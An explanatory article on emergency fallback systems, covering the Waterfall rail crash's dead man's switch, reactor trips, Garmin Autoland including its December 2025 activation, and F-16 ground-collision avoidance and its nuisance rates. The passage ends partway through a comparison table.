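# Emergency takeover by machines: programmed safety systems compared with learned control

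## What is an emergency fallback, and what makes one programmed or learned?

An emergency fallback takes control of a machine when the operator or the usual controller fails, in order to prevent or limit harm. Trains, aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors all have fallbacks, ranging from a sprung pedal to software that can land an aeroplane. Most follow rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. In others, some or all of the behaviour is learned from data, usually by a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples.

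One of the oldest fallbacks is the dead man's switch, a control that stops the machine when the operator lets go of it. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train with such a device left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and its driver very probably collapsed soon afterwards. The train kept accelerating at full power, reached a curve at about 117 km/h and overturned. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reconstructs why the dead man's switch never applied the brakes.

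A driver of this type of train could either keep a twist-grip turned on the power handle or rest a foot on a pedal. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. But the driver in the crash weighed about 118 kg, and in simulator trials volunteers of his build held the pedal in position with just the weight of their legs. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it set took only 39 to 54. The state government's Special Commission concluded that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that his legs had kept the pedal down, according to the NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

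The pedal was intact and worked correctly when investigators tested it after the crash. It responded to force on a plate, which its designers had treated as a sign that the driver was conscious. An instructor had told the railway in 1988 that the weight of his legs could hold the pedal. Some drivers also wedged it with a flagstick, and investigators found wear marks from this in all 29 cars they sampled at random.

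### Trigger, safe state and demand

The trigger of a fallback is the condition that makes it take control, in this case a released grip with no foot holding the pedal in its middle position. The safe state is the condition the fallback is meant to reach, here a stationary train. A demand is an occasion when the fallback is needed, such as the Waterfall accident, where it was needed but not triggered.

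The opposite error is a nuisance activation, an unnecessary takeover. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reported a complaint by eleven drivers who alleged that their cars' automatic emergency braking had stopped them without warning. Any trigger trades one error against the other. A more sensitive pedal would have caught more collapses, but it would also have stopped more trains whose drivers had only shifted in their seats.

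Engineers classify safety functions by how often they are needed. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), the international standard IEC 61508 defines low demand as no more than once a year and high demand as more than once a year. A third mode, continuous, covers functions that keep equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the example of fly-by-wire control of an aircraft's surfaces. The emergency fallback in any single vehicle is usually a low-demand function and may sit idle for years, so its weaknesses can go unnoticed. Apart from the drivers' daily check, the only recorded test of the Waterfall pedal was an engineer pressing it until a light came on. This showed that the pedal would engage, but not whether it would release under an unconscious driver.

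The automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor has a different sort of trigger. Engineers call it a reactor trip or scram, which NRC's *Scram*, a glossary entry by the US nuclear regulator, defines as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes how it works in one modern design:

1. Four separate sensors measure each important variable, such as pressure or neutron flux.
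2. The protection system compares each measurement with a setpoint, a limit that engineers fixed or gave a formula for.
3. A measurement beyond the limit counts as a partial trip. Two partial trips out of four on the same variable shut the reactor down.
4. Circuit breakers open and cut the current to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core by gravity.

With the two-out-of-four vote, one sensor stuck at a high reading cannot stop the plant by itself, and one stuck at a low reading cannot prevent a shutdown, since three others remain. The last step needs no power, because the rods drop when power is lost. The trigger depends only on the state of the plant, so it works the same way whether or not the operator is awake.

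### Incapacity, inattention and wrong commands

An incapacitated operator, like the driver at Waterfall, cannot act. An inattentive operator could act but is not paying attention, and a warning may be enough to correct that. In the remaining case, the operator is awake and working the controls but steering towards disaster, by mistake or on purpose.

A dead man's switch covers only incapacity. For inattention, many railways add vigilance control. After a waiting period, it turns on a warning light, then a warning sound, and finally the brakes, unless the driver responds. The train in the Waterfall accident had no such system. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the train reaching a signal near the curve, and a study for the Special Commission concluded that a vigilance system of a type already in use on other trains would have prevented the accident. The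 NSW Ministry of Transport investigators still declined to call it a full substitute, because on other stretches of track a train could reach overturning speed before the system applied the brakes.

Sleep falls somewhere between incapacity and inattention. In November 2026 Chinese traffic police saw on camera that a motorway driver was asleep while his car kept moving, apparently under its driver-assistance system. According to Global Times' *Police wake up sleeping driver as car travels with assistance system engaged* (2026), the police traced his number plate and contacted him, doing the job of a vigilance warning, and then talked him into a service area.

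Neither device protects against a wrong command, because a driver can hold the pedal, answer every warning and still leave the power on full. A fallback for this case needs a trigger that depends on the state of the machine, as the reactor's does. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) sets out what such a fallback requires in a vehicle. The operator keeps final authority until the risk becomes grave, and the automation then overrides only to restore a safe state. To do so, it must monitor the vehicle continually, predict near-term risk, compute how to avoid it and, if there is time, warn the operator.

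This kind of trigger covers all three failures, because a dive towards a hillside is the same whether the pilot has fainted, is looking at a map or has misread the altimeter. Its drawback is that it acts late. A dead man's switch can brake as soon as a hand relaxes, but an override has to wait until danger is close, without waiting too long. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the limit with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time. The "safe set" is their term for the states from which the available control can still keep the machine within its limits, and a useful trigger has to fire while the machine is in one of those states.

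The same paper describes both a human pilot and an unproven computer program as a "primary controller" with a monitor and a backup. That is why the definition of a fallback mentions the normal controller as well as the operator.

### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

A train fails safe by stopping, and a reactor very nearly does too, but shutdown alone does not make a reactor safe. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the control rods went in automatically, but radioactive decay kept producing heat and a relief valve stuck open. According to an account published by Taylor & Francis, the plant took another 16 hours to reach a safe state.

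An aircraft in flight has no such option. It must "fail operational", meaning that control continues through the failure until the aircraft is on the ground. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) notes in its definition of a safe state that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. Level flight is one such state, so when the pilot of a light aircraft collapses, a fallback such as Garmin Autoland has to fly the whole approach and landing.

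Ordinary cockpit automation can also hand control to a human when something goes wrong. Current safety assurance in aviation relies on this, according to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA. An emergency fallback that takes over because the human has failed has nobody to hand control to.

Cars are an intermediate case because they can stop, but the risk depends heavily on where. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public record does not show whether the cars had stopped as a precaution. Either way, a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, so road-vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for a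 manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop with as little risk as the situation allows.

### Four functions, each programmed or learned

A fallback has to detect that the operator has failed, perceive the surroundings, choose an action and carry it out. Simple devices can simplify or skip some of these steps. A train's dead man's switch doesn't perceive the track and can only brake, which is enough because braking is nearly always the right response on a railway. A car whose driver has passed out needs to follow its lane and avoid the vehicle ahead, so most of the difficulty is in perception.

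In a programmed system, engineers wrote the decision rules and can trace them to stated requirements. In a learned system, engineers fitted the behaviour to data, or a computer found it by trial and error. These labels suit single functions better than whole machines, as three examples show.

| Fallback | Detecting the failure | Perceiving the surroundings | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
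|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision system in a fighter | Programmed: the predicted path comes too close to the ground | Programmed: position compared with a stored terrain map | Programmed: roll wings level, then pull up | Programmed: flight-control computer |
| Car emergency stop assistant with camera perception | Programmed (time without steering input) or learned (camera on the driver's face) | Learned: a network finds lanes and vehicles in camera images | Programmed: warn, slow down, stop | Programmed: brake and steering control |
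| End-to-end driving network | Usually a separate driver monitor, programmed or learned | Learned | Learned, in the same network as perception | Mostly programmed: low-level brake and steering control |

The fighter system in the top row, Auto GCAS, has no sensor on the pilot and infers the failure from where the aircraft is heading. In the bottom row, "end-to-end" means that one network turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and speed commands, with no written driving rules in between. Detecting whether the driver is conscious is a separate problem, however well the network drives. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) reports a case on a Canadian mountain pass in which sunglasses kept the system from detecting that the driver was asleep.

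The fallback succeeds on a demand only if all four functions succeed, so its chance of success is the product of theirs:

P(success) = P(detect) × P(perceive) × P(choose) × P(carry out)

where each probability assumes that the functions before it have worked. If detection works nine times in ten and the other three work 999 times in 1,000, the whole succeeds in just under 90 per cent of demands. Better brakes would hardly change that figure. Averages can mislead as well. A pedal that works for most drivers may fail again and again for one heavy driver who sits with his feet forward.

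### Automatic, repeatable, adaptive

A system can be automatic without being AI, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The reactor trip is fully automatic and contains no AI, although some of its setpoints vary. For one trip, the AP1000's protection system continuously recalculates the permitted power by interpolating in tables of core limits, and it lowers the threshold when power is unevenly spread through the core. Engineers can still trace each number to a physical limit. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. Its definition of AI should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to execute operations automatically", as the law firm Orrick explained in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines exclude even a chess program that relies purely on rule-based search, according to the National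 Law Review.

Whether a fallback is programmed or learned depends on where its behaviour came from. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* has a good example in two systems that automatically warn airliners of a mid-air collision. Engineers designed the older one, TCAS, around scenarios, but used machine learning to develop weighted risk models for its successor, ACAS X.

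Learned systems can also be as repeatable as programmed ones, so repeatability does not distinguish the two. After training, engineers can permanently fix a network's internal numbers, which produces a frozen model that no longer changes in service. This model can return the same output for the same input every time, as written code does, if its designers also control sources of variation such as random sampling and rounding on parallel hardware. Engineers can therefore take their time testing it before it flies. In a passage that Urban Air Mobility News quoted, the FAA likewise says that assurance of such a system can form part of design and validation.

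An engineer can read written rules to see what a system will do between two test cases, but it is harder to predict what a learned system will do on an untested input. The FAA notes that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not extend readily to a system that learned its task. Alves and colleagues argue that developers use machine learning mainly because nobody can effectively write the desired behaviour as explainable logic. So a frozen model may repeat the same mistake consistently, and its developers may not find it until conditions in service differ from those in the training data, a difference known as distribution shift.

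Some controllers keep changing during operation, which is called online adaptation. The FAA calls such systems "learning AI", as opposed to "learned AI". In a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, it warns that they may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken their original safety profile. The controller used in an emergency then differs somewhat from the one that passed the tests, and two aircraft of the same type with different histories may have different controllers. Conventional controllers can adapt as well as neural networks, since engineers can write an explicit rule by which a controller retunes itself after damage. Every line of that rule may trace to a requirement, but the controller's settings in an emergency will still depend on what has happened in flight up to then.

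## How does a programmed system land an aircraft when the pilot cannot?

On 25 October 1999 a Learjet crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The pilots had not answered air traffic controllers for nearly four hours. Investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots, but they could not determine why the pilots had not received oxygen. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the accident directly inspired Garmin Autoland.

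Autoland is an emergency fallback for light aircraft and small business jets that selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway without anyone touching the controls. Published descriptions give written rules for all four functions of the fallback, from detecting that the pilot cannot fly to moving the controls.

Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, began flight tests of its Autoland system in 2014. Its engineers added virtual runways 5,000 feet above the plains of eastern Kansas to the airport database and made hundreds of simulated landings on them. They first used a real runway in February 2016, according to the magazine *Twin & Turbine*. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system received its first certification in May 2020, on a single-engine turboprop, the Piper M600 SLS.

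### Taking control

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically in three situations, which AOPA's *Hands off*, an article from the US pilots' association, and FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describe:

- **The pilot stops touching anything.** The displays ask "Are you alert?" If nobody responds, the aircraft descends to an altitude with breathable air, and Autoland follows if there is still no response.
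- **The aircraft flies erratically.** Software nudges the controls to keep speed and bank angle within limits. If the pilot keeps fighting it, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. Autoland starts if nobody then intervenes.
- **The cabin loses pressure.** A separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, starts at once.

Emergency Descent Mode by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and brings it down to 15,000 feet, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). A pilot who has passed out from lack of oxygen may recover at that altitude and take over. If nobody has cancelled the descent mode by then, Autoland activates.

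A false alarm is easy to stop. The system waits up to ten seconds before flying the aircraft if someone pressed the button, and two minutes if it activated automatically. Even after it takes over, the pilot can regain control with one press of the red autopilot-disconnect button on the control yoke.

Once active, Autoland uses the autopilot and autothrottle, which controls engine power, to hold the wings level and the speed steady. If terrain is close, it climbs instead. It sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a Mayday call on the last frequency the pilot used. Unless terrain or obstacles are near, the aircraft then flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic out of the way.

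### Choosing an airport

The system searches for airports within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter. Each airport must have a published satellite-navigation approach.

Garmin's patent describes how software could rank the candidates. In it, Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency autoland system*, give each runway a "merit" M between −1 and 1 for every factor, such as length, width, weather, flight time and whether the airport has a control tower. An ideal runway gets 1, and a negative merit means that the factor is outside its limits. Each factor also has a fixed weight K, and the runway's score is the weighted sum:

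score = K₁M₁ + K₂M₂ + … + KₙMₙ

If any merit is negative, the software subtracts the sum of all the weights, which is the highest possible score, from the runway's score. This puts the runway below zero, while a runway with every factor within limits scores zero or higher. An unsuitable runway therefore cannot outrank a suitable one, however good its other factors are. The example below uses invented numbers, with weights that add up to 10.

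| | Length (weight 3) | Weather (weight 4) | Flight time (weight 3) | Weighted sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Runway B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 5.6 | −4.4 |

Runway B is longer and closer than runway A and would have the higher total if the factors were simply added up, but its weather is just outside the limits, so the aircraft goes to A.

The software also has rules for when it has no good option or lacks information. If every runway has a negative score, it chooses the least negative. If no airport is within range, it considers only flight time. If storms block every route, it accepts increasingly bad weather until a route opens. On aircraft with several fuel tanks, it cannot detect which tank the engine is drawing from, so it assumes the emptiest.

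A patent covers possible designs, so the certified product may differ. But a later Twin & Turbine article on the version for the Beechcraft King Air, a twin turboprop, also describes runway selection by "merit-weighting".

Published figures differ on how quickly the system makes its choice. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* gives three-tenths of a second, while Twin & Turbine gives 0.8 seconds or less. The difference hardly matters, since the aircraft normally flies level for 25 seconds anyway.

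The Air Current reported that Garmin needed the selection algorithm to be robust and explainable. Explainability probably mattered because Garmin's test pilots reviewed the algorithm's choices and the weights behind them. The team was satisfied when the pilots said they would have made the same decision. An engineer can see which factor in a weighted sum put a runway first, and change its weight if the pilots disagree. Aircraft makers also set the weights and limits to suit each model. Piper, for example, specified an ideal minimum runway length of 5,000 feet for the M600 SLS, or 4,500 feet if there was no other choice.

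### Approach, landing and shutdown

The aircraft follows a route to the final approach fix, a published point where the last descent to the runway begins. The route keeps it at least 1,000 feet above terrain and obstacles. If the aircraft arrives too high, it flies a holding pattern to lose height. Autoland keeps checking the weather and can switch to another airport until the aircraft reaches the fix, after which it is committed to landing.

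Throughout the flight, a synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position, the destination runway and the expected landing time on the international emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, once the aircraft is low enough, it also broadcasts on the tower's frequency every 90 seconds. The cockpit screens hide most of the instruments and show passengers what will happen next.

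Satellite navigation guides the aircraft down to just above the runway. There it must flare, raising its nose to slow the descent before touchdown. In early tests with satellite navigation alone, results varied with signal quality, so Garmin added a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly.

Crosswinds were also difficult. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that pilots compensate for them intuitively, in a way that is hard to translate into software. On a demonstration flight that AOPA described, an M600 approached in a crosswind of about 10 knots with its nose turned into the wind. A few hundred feet up, it straightened its nose and lowered the left wing to stay on course. The autothrottle then cut the power to idle, and the aircraft touched down just left of the centreline and steered back to it.

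After touchdown, Autoland stays on the centreline by using the rudder and braking the left and right wheels separately, and it eases the brakes if a wheel slips. Garmin tested this after a heavy snowstorm, on a runway it had asked the airport not to clear. Once the aircraft has stopped, the system can shut down the engines so passengers can get out safely, and it broadcasts that a disabled aircraft is blocking the runway.

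Accidentally shutting down an engine in the air could be fatal, so the patent describes a design with several switches, each with its own condition, such as time on the ground, deceleration or brake pressure.

### What Autoland cannot do

Autoland cannot perform a go-around, the standard manoeuvre of breaking off a landing and climbing away to try again. It therefore lands even if a vehicle or another aircraft is on the runway.

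Autoland also cannot detect other aircraft, and it does not respond to TCAS, the collision-warning system used on airliners. It broadcasts its intentions but cannot follow a controller's instructions, and it may land against the flow of traffic. The FAA notice, which covers the first three models certified in 2020, warns that Autoland does not check for closed runways. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, newer software did check for them by 2024, but not every aircraft had it.

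Autoland relies on other people to see much of what is around the aircraft. It announces where it is going, and controllers and other pilots are supposed to clear the way. This works best at an airport with a control tower, which is one reason the selection rules favour such airports. At an airfield without a tower, the runway is clear only if everyone nearby is listening to the radio and moves away.

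If Autoland loses its satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. Franklin (2021) warns in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the system may not work if the aircraft has a mechanical fault, its tanks are empty or something is blocking the controls. A slumped pilot could block them. According to AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland*, the autopilot would keep the aircraft above its stalling speed after an engine failure, but the aircraft would probably come down away from any airport with its wheels up.

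The Cirrus Vision Jet has a separate fallback, a parachute for the whole aircraft. If Autoland finds no suitable runway, the screens show passengers how to deploy it.

### Why regulators accepted lower reliability

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades under a strict standard called Category III. It requires two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and precise radio beams from the ground that few airports have. The usual target for large airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Straub told The Air Current that demanding this level of availability from Autoland would have kept it out of much of the light-aircraft fleet.

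Garmin argued that an emergency-only system should not have to meet all of these requirements. Airliners land automatically as a routine operation, with healthy pilots on board, so a failure can endanger a flight that would otherwise have been safe. Autoland's safety case assumes that the pilots are already incapacitated, which Straub called a "post-catastrophic" event. Without the system, the people on board would probably die.

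A simple calculation illustrates this argument. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, that everyone aboard then dies without Autoland, and that Autoland fails one time in 100 when it is needed. Autoland would cut the rate of fatal accidents from incapacitation from one per million hours to one per 100 million. That rate is ten times the airliner limit, but Autoland would still prevent 99 per cent of these accidents, while a more reliable system that was too expensive to install would prevent none. The same reasoning applies to learned control.

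However, this argument applies only to failures to rescue an aircraft already in serious trouble, not to faults that cause an accident on an otherwise normal flight, such as an unwanted takeover or an engine shutdown in the air. Those hazards have to stay rare per flight hour, which is why the guarded button, the cancellation delay and the disconnect button matter.

The FAA and EASA generally accepted Garmin's case after extensive flight tests and an analysis of how the system could fail. Straub would not tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed or how strict a software standard applied to Autoland, and the FAA gave no details. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what failure rate the regulators would allow. In return for the relaxed standard, the flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

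### The first real emergency

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

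Both pilots were conscious and could have cancelled Autoland. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, they left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Another reason was that the Garmin emergency systems were "all-or-nothing", so the pilots could not keep some functions and switch off the rest. They monitored the flight and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

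Meanwhile, the synthetic voice was announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes on the tower frequency. The pilots could not correct this there because Autoland lets people on board transmit only on 121.5 MHz. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them mentioning this restriction, and someone else on the radio added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. On 121.5, another pilot heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft with no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic.

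The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. and stopped on the runway. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reported that the fire service treated no one, and the aircraft flew again the next day.

Early news reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, accepted the broadcast's message that the pilot was incapacitated. AVweb later added an update. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* then gave the operator's correction.

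Garmin designed Autoland on the assumption that nobody in the cockpit could fly. Straub told The Air Current that the company expected passengers to be at the front and worried about frantic people touching the wrong things. A fixed message and a single radio channel make sense for such passengers. But two able pilots needed to talk to the controller and know the system's limits, and the flight manual supplement did not mention that Autoland cannot go around.

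The trigger depends on the same assumption. After a loss of pressure, Autoland treats an uncancelled descent as a sign that the pilots are unconscious, but these pilots chose not to cancel it. The pedal at Waterfall failed in the opposite way, because the weight of an unconscious driver's legs registered as a sign that he was awake.

The event tested the system's flying in nearly the situation Garmin had designed it for. According to the operator, the pilots left the system in control, so it did much the same job as it would have done with an unconscious crew, in difficult weather over mountains. That account comes from the pilots' employer, although radio recordings support parts of it.

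The FAA said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, was collecting information to decide whether to investigate too, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026. A Garmin spokeswoman said the system had "performed as expected" and that the company was learning from the event, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

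The number of aircraft with Autoland grew from just over 800 in mid-2024 to more than 2,500 in October 2026, nearly 250 of them retrofits. Walsh counted more than 15 models with the system, including four certified in 2026. One of the four was the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, which Pilatus had been delivering with the system on board since 2025, although the function needed separate approval (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). As of mid-October 2026, the King Air landing was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), and a single success is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

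## When should a machine overrule a pilot who is still at the controls?

When Autoland starts automatically, it gives the pilot two minutes to respond before it takes control. A fighter in a steep dive may be only seconds from the ground, so a fallback for fighters has to act without waiting for a response. It also has to avoid interrupting deliberate dives.

The US Air Force began fitting such a fallback, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to its F-16s in 2014. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Some pilots have passed out, but others are conscious and disoriented, overloaded or fixated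 on a target.

### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a student from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 on a training flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. He had been turning at more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity), which drained blood from his brain.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive over the Arizona desert, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. An automatic voice in the cockpit also called out the altitude and then told the student to pull up. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

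Pilots who black out in this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). The student had less than four seconds left, by Shapiro's account in *Point of Recovery*, so no warning could have saved him. His instructor did not know whether the student or the software had pulled out of the dive until they watched the cockpit recording.

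### Finding the last moment

A simple trigger would project the aircraft's present path and take over if it met the ground. But fighter pilots point their aircraft at the ground routinely, for example to fire at targets on it, so this trigger would go off constantly. Ground-collision systems of this kind predict a different path, as Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, explain: the one the aircraft would follow if it began its escape manoeuvre now. In the F-16, the sequence is:

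1. The software predicts the escape path from the aircraft's position, motion and known performance.
2. It compares that path with ground heights in a stored digital map, adding a safety buffer above the terrain.
3. As long as the escape path clears the buffer, there is still time to recover, and the pilot keeps control.
4. When the path no longer clears it, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
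5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, control returns to the pilot.

Engineers call a takeover free of nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, give this a mathematical form. Timely means that the aircraft's smallest height above the terrain during the recovery equals the buffer:

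min over time of (aircraft height − terrain height) = buffer height

Any more clearance than the minimum needed shows that the machine took over sooner than it had to. An aggressive maneuver keeps at least one control input at its permitted maximum until the point of closest approach. If the maneuver is gentler than that, the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder, and would see the takeover as unnecessary.

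The strength of the pull-up therefore limits how long the fallback can wait. One g of any pull offsets gravity, so a 5-g pull leaves about four g to bend the path upwards, and a 2-g pull leaves one. In a shallow dive at the same speed, an aircraft loses about four times as much height in the 2-g pull-up, so the fallback has to start it correspondingly earlier.

### Three rules in order of priority

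The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements, which Shapiro lists:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, explains what ranking the system's only purpose last means in practice. If the software cannot verify the reading of the aircraft's attitude (which way up it is), it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot then has no protection, but is no worse off than in an aircraft without the system.

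Experience with warning systems explains the second rule. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground-collision warnings or turned the systems off, because so many were false. Nuisance activations can lead a pilot to switch off the protection for every flight, whereas a missed activation matters on the rare flight that is about to crash.

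A warning has to come early enough for a pilot to notice it, understand it and react, and many pilots who receive one would have pulled up anyway. An automatic recovery system needs almost no reaction time, so engineers can set it to trigger later, when fewer pilots are still planning to recover by themselves.

### How many pilots has it saved?

The latest official count appears to be from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Aviationist was still giving those figures in November 2025. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quoted an official who said 15 people were alive because of the system, but the article counted only 11 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 13 pilots saved in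 12 F-16s, so adding the three F-22 pilots would make 16.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the software, and people do not always agree. Lockheed Martin considers only one of the three F-22 cases, in Alaska in 2020, a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. A save is easier to judge when the pilot blacks out and comes round after the recovery. Popular Science also described two such cases over a Nevada test range, where the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

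The Safety Center found that the most common cause was spatial disorientation, not loss of consciousness. A spatially disoriented pilot misjudges the aircraft's position or motion, and in cloud can feel level while diving upside down.

Crash records also suggest that the system works. The FAA VAIL Project says the F-16 had gone more than eight years since installation without an accident of this type. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, made a narrower claim, telling the lab that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40/50 F-16s, the first versions to receive it.

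### The same method in a light aircraft

Small propeller aircraft also crash into terrain. They cannot climb like a fighter, but they fly slowly enough to turn tightly, so a system for them can consider three escapes: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. The software predicts all three and acts only when the last one still available is about to fail, a rule that Hook and colleagues call "last man standing". In a narrow valley, the straight climb may stop being possible well before one of the turns does.

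Hook and colleagues, at the University of Tulsa, evaluated a NASA system of this kind for the FAA. They tuned it for the Cessna 172, a common training aircraft, and simulated more than 60,000 randomly chosen situations, varying factors such as speed, bank, wind and errors in the terrain map. The system protected the aircraft in 98.45 per cent of them. Right turns succeeded most often, at 98.78 per cent, and left turns least often, at 96.61 per cent. Many of the failures occurred in steep mountains at speeds close to a stall, when the wing no longer produces enough lift.

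To measure nuisance takeovers, the team replayed real Cessna 172 flights through the software and recorded when it would have taken over. The flights came from position broadcasts near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021, and comprised 8,241 segments totalling 3,377 hours. The software would have taken over at least once in 34.05 per cent of the segments. It would have taken over 6,757 times in total, an average of twice per flight hour.

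Most of these activations happened near runways, where an aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. The software ignores threats inside a rectangle drawn around each known runway. In the March data, this reduced the share of segments with an activation from 60 to 34 per cent. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, as student pilots practised touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft lands and immediately takes off again.

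Not all of these activations were the software's fault. The broadcasts did not include bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate it, and they left out wind. Satellite positions sometimes showed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it. The 34 per cent also includes several activations on one flight that the researchers judged justified, because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any recorded runway.

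The simulations also suggest a problem in the software. Most simulated activations left a very comfortable gap between the aircraft and the terrain, so the system often took over earlier than necessary. Triggering early helps explain both the high protection rate and the high nuisance rate.

### Why did the flight tests go better?

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, reported "low nuisance operations" from tests of a related NASA system in a real aircraft. The flights included cruising, low flying at 500 feet and operations around airports. The two evaluations differed in several ways:

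| | Hook and colleagues | LeClair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NASA's EVAA, version 3.3 R1 | EVAA/MW 1.4 |
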